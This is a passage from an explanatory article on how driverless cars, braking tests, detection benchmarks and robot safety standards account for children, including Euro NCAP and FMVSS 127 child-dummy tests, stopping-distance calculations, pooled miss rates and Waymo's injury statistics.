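For each extra metre between the child and the car's path, the car can travel 11 mph faster and still stop in time. Below about 1.4 metres, it cannot stop in time at any speed, because the child reaches its path before the brakes act. The calculation assumes that the child reaches full speed at once, which overstates the risk, and that the software responds to the child's first movement, which understates it.

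To apply such a rule only to children, the car has to tell them from adults early enough to slow down gently, but the best system that Ma and colleagues tested could hardly tell them apart beyond 30 metres. Mistaking a short adult for a child delays the passengers by a few seconds, while mistaking a child for an adult may lead the car to pass too fast and too close. It therefore makes sense to give extra room to anyone who might be a child. Near a school, the car could slow down based on its location and the time of day, without classifying anybody, which would also protect children its sensors can't see.

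### The price of caution

Slowing from 25 mph to 17 mph adds about four seconds per hundred metres, or about 21 seconds on a trip with half a kilometre of school streets and parked cars. Driving that distance at 1 metre per second, the speed that Mobileye rejected, would take more than eight minutes. Few passengers would accept that, and a company whose cars drove that way would probably route them away from schools.

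Sudden braking also puts the people behind at risk. RSS includes a formula for the gap that a following car needs. If both cars are travelling at speed *v*, the one in front brakes at *a*, and the one behind reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at *b*, the gap must be at least

*vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*a*

If the following driver takes one second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the driverless car brakes at 7, the gap has to be about 15 metres at 25 mph and 9 metres at 17 mph. These figures leave out RSS's extra allowance for a following driver who accelerates before reacting. Many drivers follow more closely than that, so each time the software mistakes a bin or a shadow for a child and brakes hard, it risks a rear-end crash.

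Slowing down in advance also reduces the risk of being hit from behind. A car braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared, slows from 25 to 17 mph over about 34 metres, which gives the driver behind plenty of time to respond. If a child then runs out, the car needs less room to stop and a smaller gap behind it.

Some of the danger would remain at any practical traffic speed. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that either the public must accept some of these collisions as unavoidable or towns must change the streets so that nobody can step out from a hidden space right beside the traffic. Where parked cars leave only a metre between a hidden child and a passing car, removing a two-metre-wide parking lane would leave three metres, all in view. By the calculation above, a driverless car could then pass at 18 mph and still stop for a child who ran out.

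## What do official tests require a machine to do about children?

To find out whether a car will brake for a child, engineers pull a soft dummy across its path on a test track. If the car hits the dummy, they record how fast it was going. Some of these tests are legal requirements, and others produce the ratings that car buyers see. Almost all of them cover automatic emergency braking in cars with a human driver. The rules for driverless cars take a different form, and robots have separate standards.

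### The dummy is seven years old

The usual child dummy represents a seven-year-old. According to its manufacturer's data sheet, 4activeSystems' *4activePA* (2024), the dummy meets the requirements of several rating programmes, including those in Europe, China and Japan. It follows a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2018), for a running child of six or seven, leaning forward by about 12 degrees. The dummy has to resemble a person to cameras, lidar and radar, but do no more than cosmetic damage to a car that hits it at 60 km/h. ISO recommends dressing it in a black T-shirt and blue jeans.

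Using one dummy makes results from different laboratories comparable, and a seven-year-old is a reasonable choice because many children of that age go out without an adult. But a good result with this dummy is weak evidence about toddlers. A two- or three-year-old of average height must be 23% closer to a camera than a six- or seven-year-old of average height to look equally tall.

In August 2025 ISO published a specification for two smaller dummies, an infant of 9 to 12 months and a two-year-old. According to ISO (2025), the infant must be able to stand, sit and crawl, and the toddler to stand, walk and sit. Neither has to lie on the ground, so the dummies still don't represent a child who has fallen over, like the two-year-old in Noe Valley. The specification describes the toddler as able to "run and quickly change position", but existing test procedures use both dummies only as stationary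 targets.

These dummies are for testing cars at up to 30 km/h, especially when parking. Their lidar and radar reflections may be realistic only within 10 metres. ISO recommends measuring the radar reflections of older children and scaling them down, so the values for a toddler are estimates.

The specification contains no test or pass mark. It refers to two other standards for those, one on automatic braking during low-speed manoeuvres and one on cars that park themselves with nobody inside. Toddlers therefore appear in testing for at least one kind of automated driving, but only in car parks.

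Children on bicycles are mostly missing from the tests too. Euro NCAP's car tests use only adult cyclist dummies. 4activeSystems' *4activeBS child* describes a dummy representing a cyclist aged six or seven, which complies with a UN regulation on lorries' blind spots.

### Running out from behind parked cars

Euro NCAP is a European organisation that gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars. The child test in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) closely resembles the seven-year-old stepping out between parked vehicles. The dummy emerges from behind a small family car, which has a small SUV parked behind it. The test car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10 km/h. If it doesn't brake, it hits the dummy at a point a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way across its front. The six speeds and three impact points make 18 combinations, which the laboratory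 uses both by day and at night.

The test is scored on a scale, with no single pass mark. In the main part, a car approaching at 60 km/h gets full marks for avoiding the dummy, three-quarters for hitting it at up to 10 km/h, half for up to 20 and a quarter for up to 30. A faster impact scores nothing. The child test is worth 2.5 of the 10 points for frontal pedestrian tests, and the other tests in that group all use an adult dummy.

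The protocol's running child moves at only 5 km/h, the same speed as its walking adult, while its running adult moves at 8 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues noted that even young children can run at about 10 km/h.

This difference greatly affects the result. Suppose the test car is 1.8 metres wide and passes one metre from the parked cars. A child who comes into view at the outer edge of the parked cars has 1.9 metres to go to reach the middle of the test car's path. The table uses the half-second reaction and the braking at 7 metres per second squared from earlier examples.

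| Child's speed | Highest speed from which the car can stop | Impact speed if the car approaches at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h (the standard test) | 44 km/h | stops in time |
| 8 km/h (the running adult's speed) | 18 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 10 km/h (a young child running) | 9 km/h | 35 km/h |

If a child is really running, a car that stops for the dummy from 40 km/h could hit the child almost as hard as if it had not braked. Braking harder, at 9 metres per second squared, is possible with good tyres on a dry test track, but would raise the three limits only to 56, 23 and 12 km/h.

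Euro NCAP's child test includes ten small changes to the standard test, called "robustness layers". One raises the child's speed to 8 km/h, and others shorten the child's run-up by a quarter or change its direction by 20 degrees. With the faster child, the car only has to stay out of the lowest scoring band. The ten layers share a quarter of a point, so each is worth 0.025 points, or 1% of the score for the child test. This gives manufacturers little reason to prepare for a child who runs faster.

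Euro NCAP's separate *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) covers driveways and car parks. The child dummy either crosses behind a reversing car at 5 or 8 km/h or stands still behind it, and the car fails if it touches the dummy. In another test, the dummy stands in front of a car creeping forward, and the driver suddenly presses the accelerator, as if mistaking it for the brake. The car passes if it cuts the power, even if it still rolls into the dummy.

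These tests also use the seven-year-old dummy. A toddler behind a reversing car is easier to miss than a seven-year-old, and ISO's smaller dummies were designed for this kind of manoeuvre, so adding them would be a natural next step.

### American ratings and the law

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also has a child run out from behind parked vehicles. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the car travels at 12 and 25 mph (about 20 and 40 km/h). IIHS runs this test only in daylight, although it now runs its adult tests in the dark.

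IIHS awards points for the average reduction in speed over three runs at each test speed, which can hide a dangerous failure. A car that stops twice from 25 mph and then hits the dummy without braking has an average reduction of 16.7 mph. A car that hits the dummy at about 8 mph every time has about the same average, but a child would be much more likely to survive its worst run than the first car's.

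Ratings put commercial pressure on manufacturers, but only a legal minimum can stop them from selling a car that does badly. UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply, sets one for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. Its pedestrian requirement covers vehicle speeds of up to 60 km/h, but only for someone who crosses in full view, in daylight, at no more than 5 km/h. It therefore doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind a parked car. In the EU, pedestrian braking became compulsory for new models in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026.

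The American standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires every new light vehicle to have automatic braking for pedestrians. In its child test, the dummy runs out from behind parked cars in daylight, and a car travelling at 10 to 50 km/h must not touch it, whereas a rating would give partial credit for a slow impact. With the spacing, reaction time and 5 km/h dummy assumed above, a car at 50 km/h would have to brake at 8 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is near the limit for ordinary tyres on dry asphalt.

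The standard is not yet binding, and manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA corrected an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian in November 2024 and postponed the effective date of its amendments in January 2025. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told a court that it was preparing a proposal to extend the compliance deadline to September 2031, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article from the law firm Nelson Mullins. A legal challenge to the standard is on hold in the meantime.

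NHTSA has also delayed the new requirements in its own rating programme, including the pedestrian test, from the 2026 to the 2027 model year (Shepardson, 2025). Carmakers asked for the delay, complaining that NHTSA had not published the procedures for a related test, which measures how badly a car's front injures a pedestrian.

The table compares the four child or pedestrian tests for cars moving forward.

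| Test | Is the pedestrian hidden at first? | Car's speed | Light | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Yes, a child | 10–60 km/h | Day and night | Points for a slower impact |
| IIHS | Yes, a child | 20 and 40 km/h | Day | Points for reducing speed |
| UN Regulation 152 | No | Up to 60 km/h | Day | Avoidance at lower speeds, a slower impact at higher ones |
| FMVSS 127 | Yes, a child | 10–50 km/h | Day | No contact |

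None of these tests includes a toddler, a crouching child, a group of children or a stroller.

### Are cars getting better?

Cars have improved at braking for pedestrians, but most of the published evidence concerns adults. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars in 2019 and their newest equivalents in 2025. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that none of the older cars avoided the adult dummy at night, while the newer ones avoided it in 60% of runs. The later test had no child dummy, so it doesn't show whether these cars have also improved at braking for children.

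Manufacturers have also done better in the IIHS ratings, even though the requirements have become stricter. WTKR, an American television station, reports that 63 models have earned one of the institute's safety awards so far in 2026, compared with 48 at the same point a year earlier. Of the 63 models, 45 have earned the higher award, Top Safety Pick+. According to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), the higher award requires a "good" rating in the pedestrian test, and the basic one requires at least "acceptable". When IIHS set the 2026 rules, it announced that the braking system must now also be standard equipment for either award.

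Each IIHS pedestrian rating combines the child test with two adult tests, so the number of awards doesn't show how often cars hit the child dummy. David Aylor, who managed IIHS's active safety tests, called the child test "the toughest" when the ratings began. School Transportation News' *Latest safety tech on vehicles will try to avoid hitting pedestrians* shows that the child test used the same two speeds then as now, so IIHS could publish its average result for each model year. That would be the simplest way to find out how much cars have improved.

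Good results in track tests don't guarantee fewer crashes on the road. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, an analysis of 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles, notes that pedestrian braking prevents crashes but shows no benefit at night. The vehicles were from model years 2018 to 2023, so newer ones may do better.

### Can manufacturers tune a car to the test?

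Manufacturers know before the test how fast the car and dummy will move, where they will meet and what the dummy is likely to wear. Euro NCAP also requires the parked cars to be dark and limits their length and height. MathWorks' *Euro NCAP Test Scenarios for Protocol Specification Years 2026–2028* describes software that generates many of these scenarios and variations on them, so that engineers can run them in simulation first.

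Rehearsal can help, because a car that has practised thousands of variations should also do better on real streets. But the software may become good at detecting only this particular dummy. When AAA dressed its adult dummy in high-visibility clothing of the kind road workers wear, some cars did better at night, but at least one stopped detecting it altogether. A detector that works for a child in a black T-shirt and jeans might fail for one in a raincoat or a Halloween costume.

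Euro NCAP has several defences against manufacturers tuning their cars to the test. Manufacturers predict how their car will do in each combination, and the laboratory then checks a random selection. For the child test, it normally checks five of the 18 combinations by day and five at night. Suppose the main part of the daytime test has 12 combinations and a manufacturer has overstated the results for three of them. If the laboratory picks three at random, it has a 62% chance of picking at least one of the overstated results. This is a reasonable check on honesty, but manufacturers still know every combination in advance.

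The robustness layers go further, but mostly by varying how the dummy moves. For changes in its appearance, such as different colours or accessories, manufacturers submit data from real driving, and the laboratory runs no test of its own. AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360 Child approved by Euro NCAP* (2026) announced in June that Euro NCAP had approved a second child dummy. This could help a little, because a manufacturer that can't predict which dummy the laboratory will use has less reason to tune its software to one of them, but both dummies represent a similar child.

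A manufacturer could also improve its score by making the car brake for anything that might be a pedestrian. Euro NCAP therefore asks for evidence that false alarms are rare if a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test that starts at 40 km/h or above, and it may run extra tests in which the car should not brake.

A predictable test can still lead to real improvements. IIHS used to test whether cars would brake for another car at 12 and 25 mph. By the time it dropped this test at the end of 2022, every car it tested was getting the top rating, according to AutoInformed. The results no longer distinguished good systems from bad ones. But IIHS also found that automatic braking prevents as many as half of all rear-end crashes.

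The history of night-time braking suggests that manufacturers improve what testers measure. IIHS ran its first pedestrian ratings only in daylight, and early systems worked far better by day than at night. Night-time results improved after IIHS began testing in the dark. Cameras also work less well in the dark, so testing doesn't fully explain either the early results or the later improvement. But if testing does influence manufacturers this way, adding an IIHS child test at night and a test with a toddler dummy in front of a moving car would probably bring improvements too.

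Tuning cars to the test would be much harder if the laboratory chose the dummy's height at random between 80 and 150 cm and its speed between 3 and 10 km/h, and published the values only after the test. Results would be harder to compare, since some cars might get easier values than others. Laboratories could avoid this by choosing one random set of values each year, using it for every car, and keeping it secret until the last test.

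### The Dawn Project's demonstrations

Some campaigners have run their own tests. The Dawn Project, founded by the software executive Dan O'Dowd, released a video in August 2022 in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving software repeatedly ran into a child-sized dummy standing in its lane. Despite its name, the software requires a human driver to supervise it. In Austin in 2025, the group pulled child dummies into the road near a stopped school bus. The Tesla drove past the bus's flashing lights and hit the dummies.

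Tesla demanded that the group remove the 2022 video, and critics questioned whether the software was on during the tests. O'Dowd responded with more footage and signed statements from participants. Critics also noted that his company, Green Hills Software, sells software to other firms in the car industry. That is a good reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't show that his tests were rigged.

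The objection about timing is more serious for the Austin demonstration. Viewers need to know the car's speed and how far away the dummy was when it appeared before they can blame the software for the impact, because no car can stop in time for a dummy that appears too close. The objection doesn't apply to a dummy standing in an empty lane, which the car had plenty of time to detect. It also doesn't excuse driving past the school bus, because the car should have stopped before any dummy moved.

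Demonstrations like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is or whether other cars would do better. The group could make its case much stronger by testing several manufacturers' cars on the same course and publishing the data from every run.

### Rules for cars with no driver

A braking test leaves out much of what a driverless car should do. In the Euro NCAP test, the laboratory keeps the car at a fixed speed until one of its safety systems intervenes. This is fair for a system designed to help a human driver at the last moment. But a driverless car chooses its own speed, and the test doesn't score whether it would slow down before a hidden child appears.

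Some rules for automated driving are still based partly on the braking tests. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that take over the driving on motorways and similar roads. It requires them to avoid a pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h in full view, much as Regulation 152 does. Few children walk on motorways, so the lack of a harder test matters less there than it would in a town.

Broader rules set a general standard of driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems uses a similar comparison. The UN draft relies largely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Inspectors examine this argument and also test the car.

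The British standard doesn't single out children, but if regulators take the word "careful" seriously, it protects children better than a braking test would. It is close to the standard Koopman applies to robotaxi crashes and just as hard to quantify.

The United States seems to have no federal test of how driverless cars behave around children. FMVSS 127 applies to all passenger cars, so it should cover a robotaxi built as a passenger car, but it tests only emergency braking. NHTSA can investigate after something goes wrong, as it has with Waymo.

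A regulator could adapt the existing track test for driverless cars. The new test would keep the parked vehicles beside the road, add a school sign and a few children on the pavement, and let the car choose its own speed. A child dummy would run out on some runs but not others. The runs where no dummy runs out would show whether the car slows down in advance, and by how much. To set a pass mark, the regulator would have to decide how much delay to accept.

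### Cylinders instead of children

Safety standards for mobile robots often use much simpler test objects. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses, represents people with two cylinders. One, 7 cm across and 40 cm tall, stands upright like an adult's lower leg. The other, 20 cm across and 60 cm long, lies on the floor like part of a fallen person.

A standing toddler is more than twice as tall as the upright cylinder, so a sensor that detects the cylinder will probably detect the toddler too. But a two-year-old's ankles are only about 5 cm thick, so a sensor that sweeps a single laser beam just above the floor might find the cylinder more easily than the child.

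A robot could meet the requirement and still run into a toddler who had fallen in front of it. The lying cylinder is 20 cm high, but a two-year-old lying flat is only about 13 cm high at the chest. A laser beam sweeping the room 18 cm above the floor would hit the cylinder but pass over nearly all of the child.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, is meant for workplaces where toddlers shouldn't be. It excludes machines intended for public areas and refers readers to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, such as those that carry people or fetch things for them. Under ISO 13482, much depends on the manufacturer's own assessment of the risks, including who is likely to be near the robot. UL 3300, an American standard for robots that provide services, information, education or entertainment, is a closer fit for a robot in a shopping centre. Neither ISO 13482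 nor UL 3300 appears to require a test with a child-sized dummy.

A manufacturer could run such a test with ISO's infant and toddler dummies. They were designed for car tests, but they have to look realistic to cameras and ultrasonic sensors at close range, where a robot is also most likely to lose sight of a child. The infant dummy can crawl and both can sit, positions that an upright cylinder can't represent. The manufacturer would also have to lay the toddler dummy flat on the floor, a position the specification doesn't require.

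## Who decides which people a machine must be able to handle?

Several groups share this decision. The developers of a driverless car choose where to record, what to label and how to test. Researchers and rating bodies choose the benchmarks and test dummies, and a regulator decides where and when the cars may carry passengers. Each choice describes part of the deployment distribution, the mix of situations the cars will meet in service. Any of these choices can leave children out of that description without anyone deciding to exclude them.

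### Six decisions that can leave children out

| Decision | Who usually makes it | A sensible reason | What can happen to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and hours of recording | The developer's data team | Staff work weekday shifts | Most are in school |
| List of labels | The developer | Fewer classes cost less to label | They become "pedestrians" |
| Benchmark filter | Researchers | Small figures are hard to label reliably | Short people fall below the limit sooner |
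| Test protocol | Rating bodies and regulators | One dummy makes results comparable | A seven-year-old stands in for all of them |
| Operational design domain | The developer | A short description is easier to check | "Pedestrians" need not specify age or height |
| Permit | A state or city | Limits reduce risk while a company gains experience | The cars may start at hours when few are out |

The losses from recording, filtering and labelling multiply. Suppose children make up 100 of every 1,000 people a fleet will pass in service, but only 50 of every 1,000 in the recordings because the data team records during school hours. A 50-pixel filter might then remove half of those children and none of the adults, leaving 25 children among 975 people. If unsure labellers mark a fifth of those children as adults, 20 remain labelled as children. Their share has fallen from 10% to about 2%, even though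 everyone involved had a defensible reason for what they did.

People later in the process may not notice if children were left out. A regulator who receives a good score for "pedestrians" can't tell from it how many of the pedestrians were children, or whether any were toddlers.

### What the standards ask developers to write down

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, specifies how to describe an operational design domain. Its public draft, *Road Vehicles* (2022), sorts conditions into fixed scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain) and moving elements (such as traffic). The draft defines a vulnerable road user as a "non-protected road user such as motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians" and people with disabilities or reduced mobility. The definition does not mention age or height.

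The draft lets developers choose how much detail to give. A developer who names a broad category commits to handling every sub-category the standard lists under it. Developers may also add categories, provided they give an objective way to measure them. If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, its developer must state that limit. By the same reasoning, a developer whose car can't reliably detect people under a metre tall ought to state that.

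But a car could not enforce a height limit the way it enforces a rain limit. The draft requires the car to monitor conditions as it drives and to respond safely when it is about to leave its domain, for example by stopping or asking a human to take over. A sensor can measure rain, but a car that fails to detect a toddler can't detect that it has left its domain. The developer would therefore have to keep the car away from every place where a toddler might be, which rules out most city streets.

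ISO also distinguishes the operational design domain from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the car will run. The latter is close to the deployment distribution, but its definition doesn't mention how often each condition occurs. The draft tells developers to check their test scenarios against the written domain, but tests with only adults can appear to cover "pedestrians". The final standard doesn't include test procedures, so others must decide which pedestrians to include in tests.

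Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, and designed it around the safety case, a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe. The standard gives developers long lists of hazards and conditions, many of which they must address unless they can explain why they don't apply. These lists can remind developers of a group they have forgotten, but only if that group is listed. UL 4600 also sets no pass marks for performance, so developers who address children still decide how many to test with and how many missed detections to accept, subject to an assessor's view of whether their argument is convincing.

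### A score that barely changes if every child is missed

A single miss rate for all pedestrians is an average weighted by how many of each group are in the test. If children are a share *s* of the people, and the miss rates are *m*ₐ for adults and *m*꜀ for children, the pooled rate is

*m* = (1 − *s*)*m*ₐ + *s* *m*꜀

Children were 2.9% of the labelled people in Li and colleagues' data. On average, the eight detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children, which gives a miss rate of about 24.3% for adults and children combined. If the detectors had missed every child, the combined rate would have risen only to about 26.0%.

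A developer could also hide that failure completely. If a detector missed every child but its miss rate for adults fell by 1.7 points, its pooled score would stay the same. An engineer who chose between detectors by this score would have no reason to prefer the one that could find children.

### Counting dangerous misses more heavily

Ordinary scores treat a missed person 60 metres away on the far pavement like one stepping off the kerb. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, proposed weighting each object by how dangerous it would be to miss. Their weight combines the object's distance, how close its path will come to the car's, and how soon. For distance *d*, the score is

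κ_d = 1 − (*d*/*D*)²

Here *D* is a limit beyond which the score is zero. With a limit of 20 metres, an object 10 metres away scores 0.75. The other two scores, κ_r for the closest approach and κ_t for the time left, have the same form, and the overall weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

One high score is enough to make the weight high. An object that scores 0.75 on all three gets a weight of 0.98.

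They ranked nine detectors under 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the usual one in 567 combinations when a detection had to be within half a metre of the object to count, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 metres away. The best detectors were nearly tied, so these numbers make the effect look larger than it was. In one example, the usual winner led the runner-up by 0.5 points on the ordinary score and trailed it by less than 0.1 on the new one. The comparison covered only the detection of cars, not people.

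The weights are also weak for children because they are calculated as if everything will keep its current speed and direction, which leaves out the chance that a child on the pavement will run into the road. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, dealt with this by calculating everywhere a pedestrian could get to and finding the earliest moment the car might hit them. They used the danger weight to train detectors as well as to judge them.

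A detector learns by reducing a penalty for its mistakes. In a common form of training, the penalty for a person to whom the detector gives probability *p* is

−α(1 − *p*)² log *p*

where α is a constant. Lyssenko and colleagues replaced the exponent 2 with 2 − κ. If the detector gives a probability of 0.5 to somebody in the greatest danger (κ = 1), the penalty doubles. For somebody in no danger (κ = 0), it stays the same.

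They tested the method on pedestrians in nuScenes. The critical group was people within 20 metres whom the car could reach in under 1.7 seconds. The new training raised the share of this group detected by RetinaNet from 88.1% to 90.6%, and by FCOS from 91.8% to 95.0%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. But the group contained only 159 labelled pedestrians, so RetinaNet found four more people and FCOS found five more.

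Before the change, RetinaNet found 88% of the people in the critical group but only 44% of those in no immediate danger. Ordinary miss rates therefore count many people whom the car would have time to find later. This probably applies to children too, so a 44% miss rate in an audit may overstate how many children a car would miss at the last moment.

Weighting by danger still doesn't show how a detector performs on children. If the 159 people included children at the usual rate for nuScenes, only one or two would be children. A developer could count every child ten times. The pooled miss rate in Li and colleagues' data would then be about 28%, and it would rise to about 41% if the detectors missed every child. That increase would be hard to overlook, but someone would have to justify the choice of ten. Publishing a separate miss rate for children avoids having to choose a weight.

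### How many children would a fleet have to pass?

Detector scores are an indirect measure of safety, so a company might prefer to rely on its record on the road. Suppose its cars have passed *n* children without hitting one. If each encounter carries the same independent chance *p* of a collision, the probability of such a record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

By the usual 95% standard, the highest value of *p* consistent with the record is the one that makes this probability 5%. That gives *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*n* after no collisions and about 4.7/*n* after one.

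| Collision rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no collision | Encounters needed with one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

How hard it is to show a low rate of collisions with children depends on what counts as an encounter. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If a car passed a child every five miles, the fleet would have passed children about 54 million times. Counting each pass as an encounter would give a very low collision rate, even if the cars had hit a few children. But most of those children would have been walking along the pavement, often holding an adult's hand.

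If a child darted out in front of a car once in every million kilometres, however, the same fleet would have met about 440 such children. Even if its cars hit none of them, that would show only that they hit fewer than about one in 145. If a tenth of the children were toddlers, the limit for toddlers would be about one in 15. A perfect record is also unrealistic, because no car can stop in time for a child who appears too close in front of it.

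Waymo says that sudden appearances of pedestrians from behind parked cars "happen regularly" at its scale, so it should be able to count them. It could publish how often the person was a child, how far from the car the child appeared, how fast the car was going and whether it touched the child. Including near misses would make the evidence much stronger than counting collisions alone, because near misses are much more common.

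### What the injury figures show

Waymo reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian over those 271.3 million miles. The crash involving the girl in Santa Monica is presumably one of them. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its own total is 93% lower. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction could still be anywhere between about 84% and 97% because of chance.

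That figure includes an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that allowance, the human total would be about 63, and Waymo's would still be 89% lower. The company also adjusts the comparison for where in each city its cars drive. The reduction is too large for these choices alone to explain.

Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and type of crash, but not by the age of the person injured. A comparison for children might already be possible, because police records usually include ages. Swedler and colleagues used such records to analyse crashes by age group. If children were injured in a tenth of the 93 crashes expected of human drivers, that would be about nine crashes. If a driverless fleet had injured children in only one or two, chance could not easily explain the difference.

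The comparison with human drivers would have to account for time of day. Waymo can't adjust its human benchmark for this, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. A robotaxi fleet that often drives in the evening will pass fewer children than parents driving to school, so it will injure fewer of them even if it drives no better.

An independent study by IIHS researchers found a hint of such a difference. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report that 41% of the Waymo crashes they counted happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may drive more at night, or they could do relatively worse in the dark. Nobody outside the company can tell which without mileage by time of day.

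Teoh and colleagues read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers', which supports the company's general claim by a different method. But only one of these Waymo crashes involved a pedestrian. Waymo's rate of pedestrian crashes was 76% lower than human drivers', with a margin of error from 97% lower to 69% higher. That result is too uncertain to show whether Waymo's cars were safer for pedestrians, let alone for children.

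### Does a good average settle the matter?

One view is that a fleet should be judged by the total number of injuries. If it hurts far fewer people than the drivers it replaces, each month of delay leads to more injuries. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that introducing cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

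Koopman and others object that an average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 900 adults and 100 children a year, and a driverless fleet would injure 200 adults and 120 children. The total falls from 1,000 to 320, but 20 more children are hurt. Most of these children would never have chosen to ride in the cars or had any say in whether the cars were allowed. On this view, a company needs safety evidence for each vulnerable group and each serious hazard, whatever its overall record.

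Koopman also argues that rare situations have a "heavy tail", meaning that there are very many kinds, each very rare. For example, suppose that cars in two cities meet a situation they can't handle once every 10,000 miles. The first city has 50 kinds of such situation and the second has 50,000, and in each city all kinds are equally common. After 5 million miles in each city, the cars will have met about 500 of these situations in each. In the first city, engineers will almost certainly have seen and fixed every kind. In the second, they will have fixed only about 1% of the kinds, so the cars will get into difficulty almost as often as before.

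A child crawling after a ball, wearing a cardboard box or being pulled along on a sledge may be one of those rare cases, even though cars pass children every day. If a fleet has met hardly any such situations, its past record is weak evidence of how it will handle them, which is a good reason to test for them deliberately.

Defenders of the average can reply that the list of possible groups is endless. If a fleet were no worse for any of 20 groups, a regulator who checked them all at the usual 5% significance level would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one that looked worse. Small numbers can also mislead. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', based on three crashes. In Waymo's own figures, which cover more than five times the distance but count only injury crashes, there were 86% fewer crashes with cyclists than expected.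 A regulator who had stopped the service because of those three crashes might have caused more injuries to cyclists.

Evidence for each group can come from sources other than crashes. Track tests with child dummies, detector miss rates by height and response times to children can all reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. A regulator could start with children rather than 20 arbitrarily chosen groups, because published audits already give a specific reason to check children. Collecting this evidence would cost little compared with running a fleet.

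A regulator can sometimes allow a fleet with restrictions instead of approving or banning it outright. In the city example, slower driving near schools and parked cars might prevent the 20 extra injuries to children while keeping most of the benefit to adults. The case for early deployment is strongest when a company has already taken such steps, because delay would then protect fewer people.

In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president, David Harkey, described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate lower than humans' doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", since the human figure includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo bases its claim to be safe enough on a safety case, which it makes before releasing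 each version of the system, and uses its injury figures only as a later check.

The main disagreement is therefore about what a safety case must contain on children and who gets to see it. A crash record can't replace the evidence in a safety case, partly because the software keeps changing. Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases because separating them by release would leave too few to analyse. If one release were in use for ten weeks at 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about 1.4 pedestrian injury crashes involving children over the same distance, assuming that children are involved in a tenth of all pedestrian injury crashes. The absence of such crashes would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the release had made the cars worse around children.

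### Keeping the cars away from children

A regulator or company that lacks this evidence can limit where and when the cars run. In June 2022 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, but only between 10 pm and 6 am and at up to 30 mph. Cruise's later cut in daytime driving was a similar limit. Such limits reduce the number of children a car meets but don't improve how it responds to them.

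Suppose a fleet passes 5 children per 1,000 miles at night and 100 by day. After 10 million miles at night, it has passed 50,000 children. If it has hit none, the upper limit on its collision rate is about 1 in 17,000 per child passed. If the company then extends its service to all hours and drives half its miles by day, the fleet will pass about ten times as many children per mile, or 525,000 over the next 10 million miles. The night record is consistent with as many as 31 collisions among them. It may be an even worse guide than this suggests, because children out late at night are probably older, or with an adult, more often than those leaving school.

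A safety record built under limits on where and when driverless cars operate can mislead people who still rely on it after those limits are lifted. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to offer paid rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. Before each such extension, a regulator could require evidence of how the cars respond to the people they will newly encounter. For daytime service, that evidence could include results from tests with child dummies and from daytime runs with a safety driver.

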